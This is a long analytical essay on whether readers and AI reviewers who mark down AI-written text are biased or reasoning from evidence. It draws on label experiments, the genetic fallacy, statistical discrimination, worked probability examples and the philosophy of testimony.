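People may raise their ratings for human authors rather than lower them for AI. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023), people rated advertising copy and campaign messages produced by professionals, by AI, and by the two together. Ratings rose when people knew that a human expert had produced the text, but changed little when they knew that AI had.

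Researchers need a third group of readers, who see no label, to tell a penalty for AI from a bonus for people. Raj and colleagues had no such group, so the 6.2% difference they found could be a penalty, a bonus or some of each. The human label, "a participant in a prior study", gives readers little reason to rate a text higher, which is some evidence against a large bonus. Asking readers to choose between two labelled texts can't separate the effects either, because choosing the human text also means rejecting the AI one.

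Todasco and Cesare included an unlabelled group, which gave the lowest ratings of the three. If an AI label lowered ratings, the AI-labelled group should have given lower ratings than the unlabelled one, but the differences were not significant. An unlabelled group is also an unreliable baseline, because its members make their own guesses about the author. Their estimate of 75 minutes suggests that most of them had a person in mind. As more people come to suspect that unsigned writing is by AI, unlabelled ratings may fall towards AI-labelled ones, and researchers could mistake this for a growing preference for human writers.

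*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which has a Google DeepMind co-author, showed people short justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by language models. Participants guessed the source and said whether they agreed. Their guesses were better than chance but less than 75% correct. Overall they agreed with the models' justifications as much as with people's, and in especially hard moral cases they preferred the models'. But they were less likely to agree with a justification when they believed it came from AI, whatever its true source.

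Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But the participants guessed the source themselves, so their disagreement may have led to the guess. Participants tended to disagree with justifications that weighed costs against benefits, for example by counting lives saved, and Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may expect such reasoning from AI. A person who dislikes counting lives could therefore reject an argument and guess that a machine wrote it, without her guess affecting her agreement. Experiments that assign source labels at random avoid this problem.

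### How much AI use it takes

Most writers who use AI don't have it write everything, so the effect of a label like "written with AI help" matters more in practice than the effect of "written by AI". In the experiments by Raj and colleagues, the two labels lowered ratings by about the same amount. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that found a difference. Li and colleagues (2024) found that readers marked down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, and Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label "AI-generated" hurt a headline mainly when people took it to mean full automation. Raj and colleagues described a person "using an AI model", which leaves the person's share of the work open, and participants may have assumed it was small.

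Leysen and colleagues tested more precise descriptions of AI use on AI systems that review scientific papers. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that now requires authors to state how they used AI, and replaced only that statement, in up to nine versions. One version denied any use of AI. Others disclosed help with the writing, the code or the research, or said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and the authors had reviewed its work. The most extreme version said that AI had done everything. Six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, produced 23,652 reviews in October and November 2026.

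No reviewer gave a significantly different rating to a paper that disclosed AI help with writing, code or research. Three of the six reviewers lowered their ratings by 0.1 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 when an AI agent was credited with running the experiments. All six lowered their ratings when AI was credited with everything, by 0.2 to 4.1 points. The largest drop came from Gemini 3.8 Flash when it gave only a rating, and its drop was 0.5 when it had to write a review first.

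These results differ from those of Haverals and Martin, whose AI judges reacted strongly to a plain "AI-generated" label. The newer models may be less sensitive to labels, or a whole paper may give a reviewer more evidence to judge by than a short passage does. The experiment used only one wording for each kind of statement. Of the statements that admitted AI use, only the one in which AI did everything didn't say the authors took responsibility for the content, so the reviewers may have been reacting to that omission.

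A small average drop in ratings can still change which papers are accepted. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers by one AI reviewer's ratings, then added the statement about an AI agent to one accepted paper at a time. With the three AI reviewers that rated such papers lower, the share of accepted papers that were then rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than after a second review with no change of statement. Many accepted papers were only just above the cut-off. The same applies to a magazine that prints a few stories out of every hundred it receives, where a 6% drop could keep out a story that would otherwise have just got in.

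It is unknown whether human reviewers react the same way to such statements. In a related study cited by Leysen and colleagues, machine learning experts rated three versions of a paper's abstract, one written by people, one written by a model and one edited by a model. Experts who knew how each version was produced rated all three higher than those who had to guess, and most often chose the AI-edited version. People who work on AI may view it more favourably than others do.

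### Famous names among human authors

Labels also change how people judge human work. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Each reviewer saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's name, or no name. Of those who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

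The paper did 17 points worse under an unknown human name than it did anonymously, and 25 points better under a famous one. The 42-point gap between the two names is larger than any of the shifts between human and AI labels in the table above. The measures are not strictly comparable, since a reviewer who recommends rejection isn't choosing between two texts, but a gap this large suggests that the AI label isn't a unique case. Reviewers may have had some reason to trust a Nobel laureate more, just as readers may have some reason to trust AI less, and neither experiment shows how much of the difference those reasons justify.

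AI reviewers may also favor authors with prestigious affiliations. Leysen and colleagues cite two studies in which AI reviewers rated identical manuscripts higher when the authors came from prestigious institutions, and another that found no such effect.

Fame can also exaggerate an apparent preference for human writing. In an older experiment that Haverals and Martin cite, people found the same metaphors more meaningful when they believed a "famous 20th-century poet" had written them than when they believed a computer program had. Adding an unknown human poet to the comparison could show how much of the gap comes from fame.

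A well-known case in publishing is *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel that came out in April 2013 as the first book by Robert Galbraith. It had good reviews but sold only about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain in its first months. In July *The Sunday Times* revealed that J. K. Rowling had written it, and it soon went to the top of Amazon's bestseller list.

The book's text stayed the same, but sales are different from ratings. Most of the new buyers had not read the novel when they bought it, and the news also brought it publicity and bookshop space that a first novel rarely gets. The name affected whether people opened the book at all. Label experiments don't measure this effect, because participants have to read whatever the researchers give them. If an AI label mainly makes people pass over a story, the 6.2% drop in ratings would be an underestimate of the harm to the author.

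## When judging by source is a bias and when it is evidence

People tend to rate the same text lower when they believe AI wrote it. Many defenders of AI writing conclude that these readers are making a mistake. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. The quality of a text belongs to the text itself.
2. Two identical texts therefore have equal quality.
3. Changing the label changes how readers rate an identical text.

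If the rating moved and the quality did not, the change in rating seems to be an error.

### The argument from identical texts

Ratings almost certainly change with the stated author. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), which covers the same retellings of Queneau's anecdote as Haverals and Martin's paper, the shift stayed about the same size when the researchers left out individual styles such as science fiction.

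The literary scholar Martin Puchner, in *Words, words, words*, coins the term "ad machinam fallacy" for attacking an argument by claiming that a machine wrote it. Several readers had attacked his essay about AI this way. He insists that he wrote it himself, and admits that he has made the same accusation against others.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises, even if they are all true. A rating is a reader's estimate of quality, and estimates of the same thing can reasonably differ when people have different information. Suppose a driver hears "The bridge will hold your car" from either the engineer who inspected it or a child fishing underneath. The sentence is equally true either way, but the driver should be more confident when the engineer says it. The argument also needs the premise that once readers have read a text, they can learn nothing more about its quality from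 its source. Whether this is true depends on the text and on how well the reader can check it.

Bias is also narrower than error. Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* treats a bias as a systematic departure from a norm, such as the norm that a referee should favour neither team. Many of these norms require people to treat like cases alike. A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that some systematic mistakes aren't biases. A referee who misunderstands a rule and misapplies it to both teams equally is incompetent but not biased. Similarly, a reader who overrates every text with long words, whoever wrote it, has poor judgment but no bias about source. She is biased about source if she treats AI and human texts differently when the source has no bearing on what she is judging.

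The reviewer adds that believing misleading evidence isn't bias either. People once thought the sun went round the earth because it looked that way. Participants in a label experiment are in a similar position when researchers label a human story as AI-written. If they rate it lower because most of the AI stories they have read were poor, they are reasoning sensibly from a false label.

### What an origin can show

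The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, gives a well-known example. Researchers in Nazi Germany discovered that smoking harms bystanders, and Hitler gave money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. When Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry drew attention to this history, which has no bearing on whether smoke harms bystanders.

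Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why origins are usually irrelevant. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true whether a priest or a convict holds it, and even if a blow to the head caused it. An argument is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true, and neither condition depends on who wrote it. So a good objection to a model's proof has to identify a fault in the proof, such as a gap, rather than just point out that a model wrote it.

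A claim's origin can still affect how likely it is to be true. Klement gives the example of a person with good eyesight who looks at a cat in daylight from a few feet away. Beliefs formed this way are almost always correct, so learning that a belief has this origin gives us good evidence for it.

A source's unreliability is not by itself a reason to think its claims are false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time. Someone who learns that a friend's belief came from the toy loses a reason to accept it but gains no reason to think it false. To infer that a claim is false, she would need a source that is wrong more often than right, which Klement calls "anti-reliable". He thinks such sources are rare, but he allows that an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions might be one.

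The astrologer is a useful comparison for AI errors. A model that guesses whether free buses cut traffic has a fair chance of being right, but if it makes up a figure of 31% for the reduction, that figure is almost certainly wrong, because so many others were possible. An unreliable source therefore gives a reader little reason to reject a vague claim, but much more reason to doubt a precise one she has no other evidence for.

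Klement also notes that it is hard to say how narrowly to describe the process that produced a belief. "AI wrote it" covers both an answer to a ten-word prompt that the writer never read and a careful translation of a scholar's own paper, and the translation is much more likely to be accurate. Someone who knows which process a writer used should judge the text by that process rather than by the average for all AI text.

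Better evidence can make the origin of a belief irrelevant. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but many experiments have since confirmed it, so the reliability of dreams no longer matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, uses this example in *The Genetic Fallacy* and argues that people should pay attention to sources when clear evidence is missing. He also advises being suspicious of attacks on the origin of a belief one already dislikes. On his advice, a reader who discovers that an article she believed last year was written by AI should reconsider what she took from it, without assuming that it was all false.

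### When the text makes the source irrelevant

One piece of evidence screens off another if the second makes no difference once the first is known. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explains the idea with a lawn sprinkler that wets the pavement. The sprinkler runs only at night, for a tenth of the night, and when it is running the chance that the pavement is slippery is 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%, whether or not she also knows it is night, because the time of day affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

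The matching condition for a text and its source is:

P(quality | text, source) = P(quality | text)

If the probability that a text is good is the same given the text alone as it is given both the text and its source, then the source adds no information about its quality, and lowering a mark because of it is a mistake.

In this formula, "text" has to mean what the reader has learned by reading. If it meant the words themselves, fully understood and checked against the facts, the two sides would be equal whenever quality depends only on the text. Real readers skip passages, misunderstand others and take claims on trust, so knowing the source may help them judge what they missed.

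Yudkowsky applies the idea to a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. At first, a listener reasonably believes the geologist far more. Then both give equally good, full technical arguments, and their references check out. The geologist now has at most a small advantage if the listener can follow the arguments. If the listener can't, the arguments are just "impressive noises", and the speaker's authority matters as much as before.

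Yudkowsky accepts that some reliance on authority remains in practice, because an expert is more likely to know of evidence against a claim, and a listener can't tell from the arguments alone what a less informed speaker has left out. The economist Robin Hanson replied that people rarely publish full technical arguments for audiences who can understand them, and that the published arguments are often a small part of what convinced their authors. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people generally give authority too much weight when they could partly evaluate the arguments themselves.

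Another commenter, writing 17 years later, thought the opposite error was now common. One flaw can invalidate a proof, a partial evaluation may miss it, and listeners often overestimate how well they understand a subject. Someone who claims to judge an AI text purely on its merits may therefore believe she has checked it fully when she has only found it convincing.

### A dispute about fonts and fraud

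On the EA Forum, an effective altruism website, a writer complained about the response to a post written with AI help. The writer had used AI to develop the ideas, structure the argument and draft the text, choosing what to keep at every step. The most popular comments were about detecting the AI. The writer thought that readers who suspected AI use demanded more rigour than they did of similar posts, which would discourage people who had good ideas but little time or weak English. The writer wanted readers to engage with ideas "based on their merit".

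One reply compared AI use with two other facts about a paper. If a paper is in Comic Sans, a font that looks like children's handwriting, a reader may suspect that it isn't serious. Once she has read it carefully, she should drop the suspicion, because the font gives her no further evidence about the paper. But if she learns that the author has a record of faking data, she should stay sceptical even after a careful reading. Faked data can look exactly like real data, so the author's record is still evidence after she has read the paper.

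People who call it a bias to judge a text by its source treat AI authorship as irrelevant, like the font, while many critics treat it as a reason for distrust, like the name of a known fraudster. Each comparison suits some texts. AI authorship matters little for a short logical argument with no factual claims, since everything needed to judge it is on the page. It matters more for an article that reports dozens of statistics, at least to a reader who won't look them up.

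The writer thought it reasonable to use signs of AI to decide what to read, because time is limited and the signs are a fair guide to quality, but called it "pure prejudice" to mark a post down because of those signs after reading it. The writer compared the signs to crime statistics, which the police might use to decide whom to investigate but which a judge must not use to lower the standard of proof.

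The distinction is sound when the reader has checked everything that matters. Most people who vote on forum posts have read the post once and believed the parts they couldn't check, so they are still partly deciding what to trust. The comparison with a court also brings in a concern other than accuracy. Courts exclude some informative evidence because convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong. Another participant replied that wrongly dismissing a decent post does far less harm, and that a presumption of innocence doesn't suit a website where strangers can post unlimited text with almost no effort.

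The writer also objected to readers who treat similar faults as minor in a human text and serious in an AI one. This can be a bias, but it isn't always. A wrong date in a historian's article may be a slip, while in an AI article it may be a sign that the model invented other details too. A reader who hasn't checked those details then has reason to trust them less. If she has checked them and found them correct, the wrong date should count equally against both articles.

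### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of the human posts on a forum are good, but only 10% of the AI posts are. A reader skims each post and recognizes 90% of the good ones, whoever wrote them. The reader also mistakes 20% of the bad human posts and 50% of the bad AI posts for good ones, because bad AI prose more often looks competent at first glance.

Out of 1,000 human posts, 360 of the 400 good ones pass and 120 of the 600 bad ones do, so 75% of the passing posts (360/480) are good. Out of 1,000 AI posts, 90 of the 100 good ones pass and 450 of the 900 bad ones do, so about 17% of the passing posts (90/540) are good.

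Now suppose the reader fully checks each post instead, following the argument and looking up the facts. This check passes 95% of good posts and 1% of bad ones, for both kinds of author.

| | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|
| Good before anyone reads them | 40% | 10% |
| Good, among those that pass a skim | 75% | 17% |
| Good, among those that pass a full check | 98% | 91% |
| Good, among those that pass a perfect check | 100% | 100% |

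If a check passed every good post and no bad one, the source of a checked post would be no further evidence of its quality. Any penalty for AI authorship after such a check would be a bias.

The same results follow from a short formula:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of good posts that pass / share of bad posts that pass)

For human posts, the odds of being good start at 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and the skim multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, giving 3 to 1. For AI posts, the odds start at 0.11 and the skim multiplies them by 1.8, giving 0.2, or a probability of 17%. The source therefore matters because human and AI posts differ both in how often they are good and in how much a skim reveals about them. If the skim caught bad AI posts as well as it catches bad human ones, the probability for AI posts would be 33%.

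The example also shows how large a reasonable penalty should be. Suppose a good post deserves 8 out of 10, a bad one deserves 3, and the reader gives each post its expected mark. After a skim, the human post gets 6.75 and the AI post gets about 3.8, a difference of nearly three points. After a full check, they get 7.9 and 7.6. Under these assumptions, the magazine's reader, who lowered a story from eight to five, would have been about right if she had only skimmed it. After a full check, her penalty would have been more than eight times too large.

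The same standard can also require more checking for one kind of post than another. If the reader recommends only posts that are at least 70% likely to be good, she can recommend a human post after a skim, but she has to check an AI post fully. She requires the same confidence in both cases, though the writer on the EA Forum would see an unequal demand for rigour. The extra checking is unpleasant for someone who wrote a good post with AI help, and the remedy is to make checking easier, for example by giving sources for every claim.

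The calculation isn't specific to AI. If 40% of the AI posts and 10% of the human ones were good, a post that passed a full check would be 98% likely to be good if AI had written it and 91% likely if a person had. For a post that passed only a skim, the figures would be 55% and 33%. The gap after a skim would be narrower than in the original example because a skim still catches fewer of the bad AI posts. Anyone who justifies marking down AI text by its average quality should be willing to mark down human text where it is worse on average.

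### Whether polish has stopped being a good sign

The example assumes that a quick look reveals less about AI text than about human text. *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything*, another EA Forum post, claims that AI writing is "vague and wrong in hard-to-notice ways", which would support this assumption. Two sets of data on real writing also support it.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million scientific preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review). They estimated from each abstract whether a language model had helped write it, and measured the complexity of the prose by sentence and word length. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

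Among papers written without a language model, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published, but among papers written with one, they were less likely. The same reversal appeared in the scores experts gave to 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference. Before language models, an editor could treat sophisticated prose as weak evidence of a paper's merit, but in the model-assisted papers it was associated with lower merit.

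Kusumegi and colleagues could not rule out other differences between the groups, and a paper can be unpublished because it is recent. Some reviewers may also have recognised a language model's style and marked papers down for it, so the reversal could partly reflect the penalty whose fairness is in dispute. The papers run only to mid-2024, and newer models may produce a different pattern.

Job applications provide a cleaner comparison because researchers know when a tool arrived. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a website for hiring people for short jobs, gave its higher-paying members a tool that wrote a cover letter for any job with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured how closely over five million letters matched the wording of the job descriptions. Before the tool arrived, applicants with better-matched letters were more likely to hear from the employer.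 Afterwards this correlation fell by 52%, and it fell more among employers who had recently hired for similar work.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the same website and found that a good letter was no longer evidence of the applicant's effort, which is one reason employers might care less about it. Before language models, applicants who put more effort into a letter tended to write a more convincing one. Among letters written with the tool, more effort went with a slightly worse match to the job, though even low-effort letters were better on average than the old ones.

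Employers on the site couldn't see who had used the tool, and Cui and colleagues found that the correlation also fell for letters written without it. Hiding the source spread suspicion to people who had written their own letters as well. Employers relied more on applicants' ratings from earlier jobs, which favours established workers over newcomers. Kusumegi and colleagues warn of a similar effect in science, where editors who can no longer rely on good prose may pay more attention to an author's reputation and university.

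A label that only identified AI use would give these employers limited help because it wouldn't show how much work the applicant had done. Applicants submitted most of the tool's letters with little or no editing, but those who spent more time editing were more likely to get the job.

The source of a cover letter matters because its reader wants to learn about the writer. Michael Samoilov, replying to an objection in a discussion of his essay *A Thoughtful Defense of AI Writing*, distinguished evaluative reading, in which the reader uses the text to judge its writer, from expository reading, in which the reader wants to understand an idea. An employer who finds out that a model wrote a letter can learn less about the applicant from it, even if every sentence is excellent, but someone reading a model's explanation of inflation loses nothing of that kind.

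Samoilov argues in the essay that readers should judge AI writing by whether it is any good. He thinks that readers who look for signs of AI become suspicious of human writing too, and stop learning from it. He advises a reader who thinks "This writing sounds bad. Is it AI?" to stop reading without finding out. He calls it paranoia to think "This sounds like AI. Is this writing bad?"

This is good advice for a reader who can recognise bad writing. But the reader he calls paranoid may just be careful if errors in her subject are hard to spot. One commenter described searching for instructions for a video game and repeatedly finding AI-written pages that looked helpful but were made up. He said his dislike of AI writing was an estimate of whether a page was worth his time, which he lowered after each disappointment. He made an exception for people who use AI to translate their own work, since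 the value of a translation depends mostly on the original.

Samoilov agreed that much AI text is worthless, but worried that a rule of thumb would turn into a belief that AI writing is inherently bad. His worry is reasonable, since a reader who stops opening AI-written pages never finds out whether they have improved.

### Telling a proxy from a dislike

A reader may mark AI text down because she uses source as a proxy and thinks the text is more likely to be bad, or because she dislikes AI text as such, in which case she would mark it down even if she knew it was good. Economists make a similar distinction about employers who treat groups of people differently. They call it statistical discrimination when an employer relies on group averages, and taste-based discrimination when the employer acts out of dislike.

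A third possibility is that the reader uses the source as a proxy for quality but is wrong about the average quality of writing from that source. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) found that fewer than 7% of economics papers on discrimination considered this possibility in their analysis. The paper also shows that many combinations of dislike and mistaken belief can produce the same unequal treatment, so the treatment alone doesn't reveal its cause. Likewise, if ratings drop when a text is labeled as AI-written, the drop alone doesn't show how much is due to dislike and how much to mistaken belief.

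Bohren and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the causes. Participants acting as employers saw profiles of workers who had answered a set of questions. They stated the highest wage they would pay each worker, knowing that they would earn more if the worker had answered more questions correctly. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. When asked, they mistakenly predicted that the Americans would do much worse. After they learned the true averages, their offers moved toward correcting the mistake. A researcher who assumed that the employers knew the averages from the start would have concluded instead that they disliked Americans.

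Researchers could study readers of AI text in the same way. They could ask each reader what share of AI posts she expects to be good, then have experts grade a sample without knowing who wrote each post. If she expects 2% and the true figure is 10%, she would still be too pessimistic after a full check, putting the chance that an AI post that passes is good at 66% when it is really 91%.

Another test is to tell the reader what share of AI posts are good. Bohren and colleagues note that giving people the correct figure can help to distinguish those who simply lacked information from those who had a motive for believing the worst. A reader who lacked information should become more generous towards AI posts. If she accepts that a tenth are good and still gives the same marks, low expectations were probably not the main cause of her low marks.

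Letting a reader examine the text more closely should also help show whether her penalty is a proxy or comes from dislike. A proxy penalty should shrink as she learns more about the text and disappear when she has nothing left to check, while a penalty that comes from dislike should remain. Gemini 3.8 Flash's penalty shrank when it had to write a review first, as one would expect of a proxy. The large label effect in Zhu and colleagues' experiment also fits a proxy, if it was large because their texts were hard to tell apart. Raj and colleagues' article about AI's abilities left the penalty unchanged, but this is only weak evidence of dislike, because the article didn't tell readers how often AI poems are good.

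The question researchers ask also matters. Someone who has just finished a poem knows fairly well whether she enjoyed it, so a guess about how often AI poems are enjoyable should add little. If she reports less enjoyment under an AI label, either the label changed her experience or she is reporting something other than enjoyment. Use of the label as a proxy is a more natural explanation when readers are asked whether an article is accurate.

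Economists also use an outcome test, which checks how accepted cases turned out. If an editor holds AI posts to a higher standard because she dislikes them, the AI posts she accepts should turn out better than the human ones. But the test is easy to misuse. The reader in the worked example requires a 70% chance that a post is good, so she accepts human posts after a skim and AI posts after a full check. Of the posts she accepts, 75% of the human ones and 91% of the AI ones are good. By this test she looks prejudiced against AI, although she used the same standard for both. A better test would compare the posts of each kind that she was only just willing to accept.

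In *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, Low and Pistaferri (2025) study officials who decide disability insurance claims and show that outcome tests can also miss real discrimination. Researchers need to know what the decision-maker was trying to achieve, what information she had, and, from independent data, which applicants were really disabled. For AI writing, they would need to know whether an editor wanted accurate articles or popular ones, how thoroughly she read them, and how people who didn't know the source rated them.

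A person may have other reasons to prefer human authors, such as wanting them to earn a living. These reasons may be good, but they are not evidence about the text. If a reader lowers her mark for accuracy because she wants writers to keep their jobs, the mark no longer reflects only how accurate the text is.

### Truth, usefulness and the words on the page

So far we have assumed that a text's quality depends only on the text. For truth, this is nearly right. Whether a sentence about rainfall in Peru is true depends on the sentence and on the rainfall in Peru, not on whether a person or a model wrote it. If a reader judges only whether an article is true, she should reach the same verdict on identical articles by a person and a model once she has checked them.

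Usefulness depends more on the reader's situation. Suppose a local guide and a model whose work nobody has checked write identical, correct descriptions of a safe path across a marsh. A walker with no other information can sensibly follow the guide's description but would be reckless to follow the model's, so only the guide's helps her cross. Once she has crossed and knows the path is safe, the two are equally useful to her because she no longer has to take either on trust. If the model had a better record than the guide, its description would be the more useful one before she crossed.

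Defenders of AI writing can therefore keep the premise when judging whether a text is true, or whether it is useful to people who can check it. The premise does not cover a patient reading about a drug, or anyone else who must act before she can check. She needs a reason to rely on the text, and its source may be the only one available. The premise also does not settle how to judge literature, since some people think that how an author made a work is part of its worth.

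The meaning of some sentences also depends on who wrote them. "I saw the crash" may be true when a witness writes it and false when a model does. *Genetic Fallacy*, an entry on the Fallacy Files website, distinguishes testimony from argument. Whether a speaker is a liar doesn't affect whether her argument is valid, but it matters a great deal when she asks others to take her word for what happened.

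## Whether AI text can stand in for someone's word

Testimony is a person's word, offered for others to rely on and question. A neighbour who tells a driver that a bridge is closed gives testimony, and so does a hotel guest whose review mentions bedbugs. Most of what people know about medicine, history or the news depends on other people's word, because nobody has time to check it all.

Philosophers usually think a speaker is worth believing if she is competent, meaning she is in a position to know, and sincere, meaning she says what she believes. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, gives the example of a student who mentions being from Vermont. A listener believes it, taking both conditions for granted. Philosophers disagree about whether that is reasonable. According to *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), reductionists think a listener needs ordinary evidence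 that the speaker is reliable, while antireductionists think she may believe a speaker by default.

A report is evidence because the speaker would probably have said something else if the facts had been different:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if it is true / chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose one hotel in ten has bedbugs. A guest who finds them reports them 80% of the time, and a guest who doesn't find them reports them 1% of the time. A guest's report multiplies the odds by 80, so the chance that the hotel has bedbugs rises from 10% to about 90%. Now suppose a rival hotel asks a language model for an angry review. The model is equally likely to mention bedbugs whether or not the hotel has them, so its review leaves the chance at 10%, even if it matches the guest's review word for word.

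### A memoir that was not one

People can cause the same loss without AI. Binjamin Wilkomirski's fake Holocaust memoir, *Fragments*, came out in German in 1995 and in English in 1996. Its narrator describes surviving the camps at Majdanek and Birkenau as a small child and reaching Switzerland at the end of the war. According to Publishers Weekly's *Schocken Books Cancels Fake Holocaust Memoir* (1999), critics had called it a masterpiece. The English translation won a National Jewish Book Award for autobiography.

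About three years after the book first appeared, journalists began to question it. Wilkomirski's literary agent hired a Swiss historian, Stefan Maechler, to investigate. He interviewed eyewitnesses and relatives in seven countries and, according to Penguin Random House's *The Wilkomirski Affair*, found facts that completely refuted the book. In October 1999 the Jewish news agency JTA reported that a draft of his study indicated Wilkomirski had been a Christian child living in Switzerland during the war. The German publisher withdrew its hardback copies, and the American one stopped reprinting and advertising the book.

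The text of *Fragments* had not changed, and anything in it that survivors and historians had confirmed was still true. But readers could no longer learn from it what a small child had seen in Majdanek, because its author had not been there.

Wilkomirski may not have been lying. The Village Voice's *True or Faux* describes him as believing his own story. If so, the book had a human mind and sincere feeling behind it, but it still failed as testimony because he was not in a position to know. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Holocaust Fantasy* notes that Maechler later published his findings together with the complete text of the memoir. In that volume, the memoir is evidence about Wilkomirski instead of about the camps.

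### The argument that nobody is speaking

The best-known case against passing off AI text as one's own word is *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a LessWrong post by TsviBT. The site's rules about AI text now build on it. TsviBT starts from the claim that readers care about the thinking that produced a text, often more than about the words. As of 2025, TsviBT says, a language model's text has no such thinking behind it, so it can't do for readers what human text does. TsviBT concludes that people shouldn't share or read it as though someone had written it.

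TsviBT writes that "text does not screen off thought". Two people could think in different ways and publish identical posts. A reader who wants to ask a question, or to decide whom to believe next time, still needs to know how each of them arrived at what they wrote.

People who assert something stake some of their reputation on it. Others notice who turns out to be right, and may come to trust one friend about mathematics and another about how to handle a quarrel. TsviBT compares this to keeping accounts, and likens excusing a false post as only AI output to falsifying the books.

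Readers also want to trace a claim to its origin. In one of TsviBT's examples, David thinks people should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has only one witness. AI text can hide a shared source like this. If ten people ask the same model about a medicine and post its answer as their own opinion, a reader will think ten people reached that opinion independently.

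TsviBT also makes a practical argument against posting a model's text. If the text contains something surprising and the person sharing it hasn't looked into it, she doesn't know enough to post it. If she has looked into it, she could write something better herself. If the text contains nothing surprising, she has little reason to post it. One commenter objected that making text readable is a separate skill, which not everyone has. That seems right, since a nurse who has checked every line of a drug leaflet may still write worse leaflets than a model does.

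### Which texts need a person behind them

The claim that readers care about the thinking behind a text is true of only some texts. Another reply to the post imagines two extreme cases. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, anyone who starts with a positive whole number and keeps halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, will eventually reach 1. A reader with a computer could check the number, so it would be just as valuable if a model had produced it. The other case is a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses, which would be worthless if a model had made them up.

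A machine-checked proof that a model has rewritten in ordinary prose is similar to the case of the Collatz number. A program has checked every step, so readers can know the theorem is true without trusting the writer of the explanation. In a July 2026 comment on *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Matthew Braham asked whether an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be worth reading.

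Someone who understands both the theorem requested and the theorem proved still has to vouch that they match. Thomas (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, passes on a warning from Derek Jones that a model sometimes swaps a problem for an easier one and proves that instead. If a mathematician asks for a proof about all whole numbers and the model proves the claim only for even ones, a proof checker will accept the proof because every step is correct.

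Tanswell and Berg (2025) go much further. They argue that proofs by language models can never give properly mathematical justification, whether a computer or a person checks them. Even if they are right about what mathematicians should count as justification, a reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can learn that from a checked proof.

An encyclopedia entry doesn't need one particular author either. Magnus recalls that in 2006 The New York Times asked, with Wikipedia in mind, whether an article can be credible when nobody knows who wrote it. Wikipedia's readers can look up the sources it lists and expect other people to have corrected some of the mistakes. An AI-written entry can be as useful if its sources exist and support it.

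A published bread recipe normally implies that someone has baked the loaf. This matters even to a reader who only wants the bread to rise and doesn't care who wrote the recipe. If a model has put together plausible quantities and nobody has tried them, the reader is the first to test them.

A memoir depends on its author's word throughout, and a product review depends almost entirely on the reviewer's. "The handle came off after a week" is no use to a shopper unless somebody owned the kettle. A model can still write a useful summary of 400 real reviews, as long as nobody presents it as a customer's experience.

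A condolence letter depends on its author for a different reason. The bereaved reader has nothing to check, but she wants to know that her friend thought about her and her loss. A letter that a model wrote in ten seconds is weak evidence of that, even if every sentence in it is true. Patrick Lin, another commenter on Daily Nous, notes that people can feel disrespected by AI-written emails and eulogies. But many people send printed cards with somebody else's verse, and few recipients mind, because they know what signing a card involves. A friend who spends an hour getting a model to describe one particular afternoon correctly has arguably done more than someone who signs a card.

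Whether readers want a text written by a person doesn't depend only on its subject. A doctoral student replied to TsviBT's post that they send their supervisor rough mathematical ideas and get them back rewritten by a language model. The rewritten versions look more like a published paper, but the student doesn't find them helpful. Presumably the student wanted to know what the supervisor thought.

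### Whether it matters if a model has a mind

Several people disputed TsviBT's claim that a model produces text without thinking. One pointed out that GPT-5, given a hard enough task, writes code, corrects itself and looks up information. TsviBT answered that models may have the mental states needed for grammar or for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, but that they lack the deeper processes that create new concepts.

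Models have helped to prove theorems that people couldn't, so it is now hard to claim that they investigate nothing. The narrower claim about concepts may still be right. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote in a comment on Daily Nous that he had heard AI proofs produce fewer ideas that mathematicians can reuse, though he wasn't sure this was true or would stay true.

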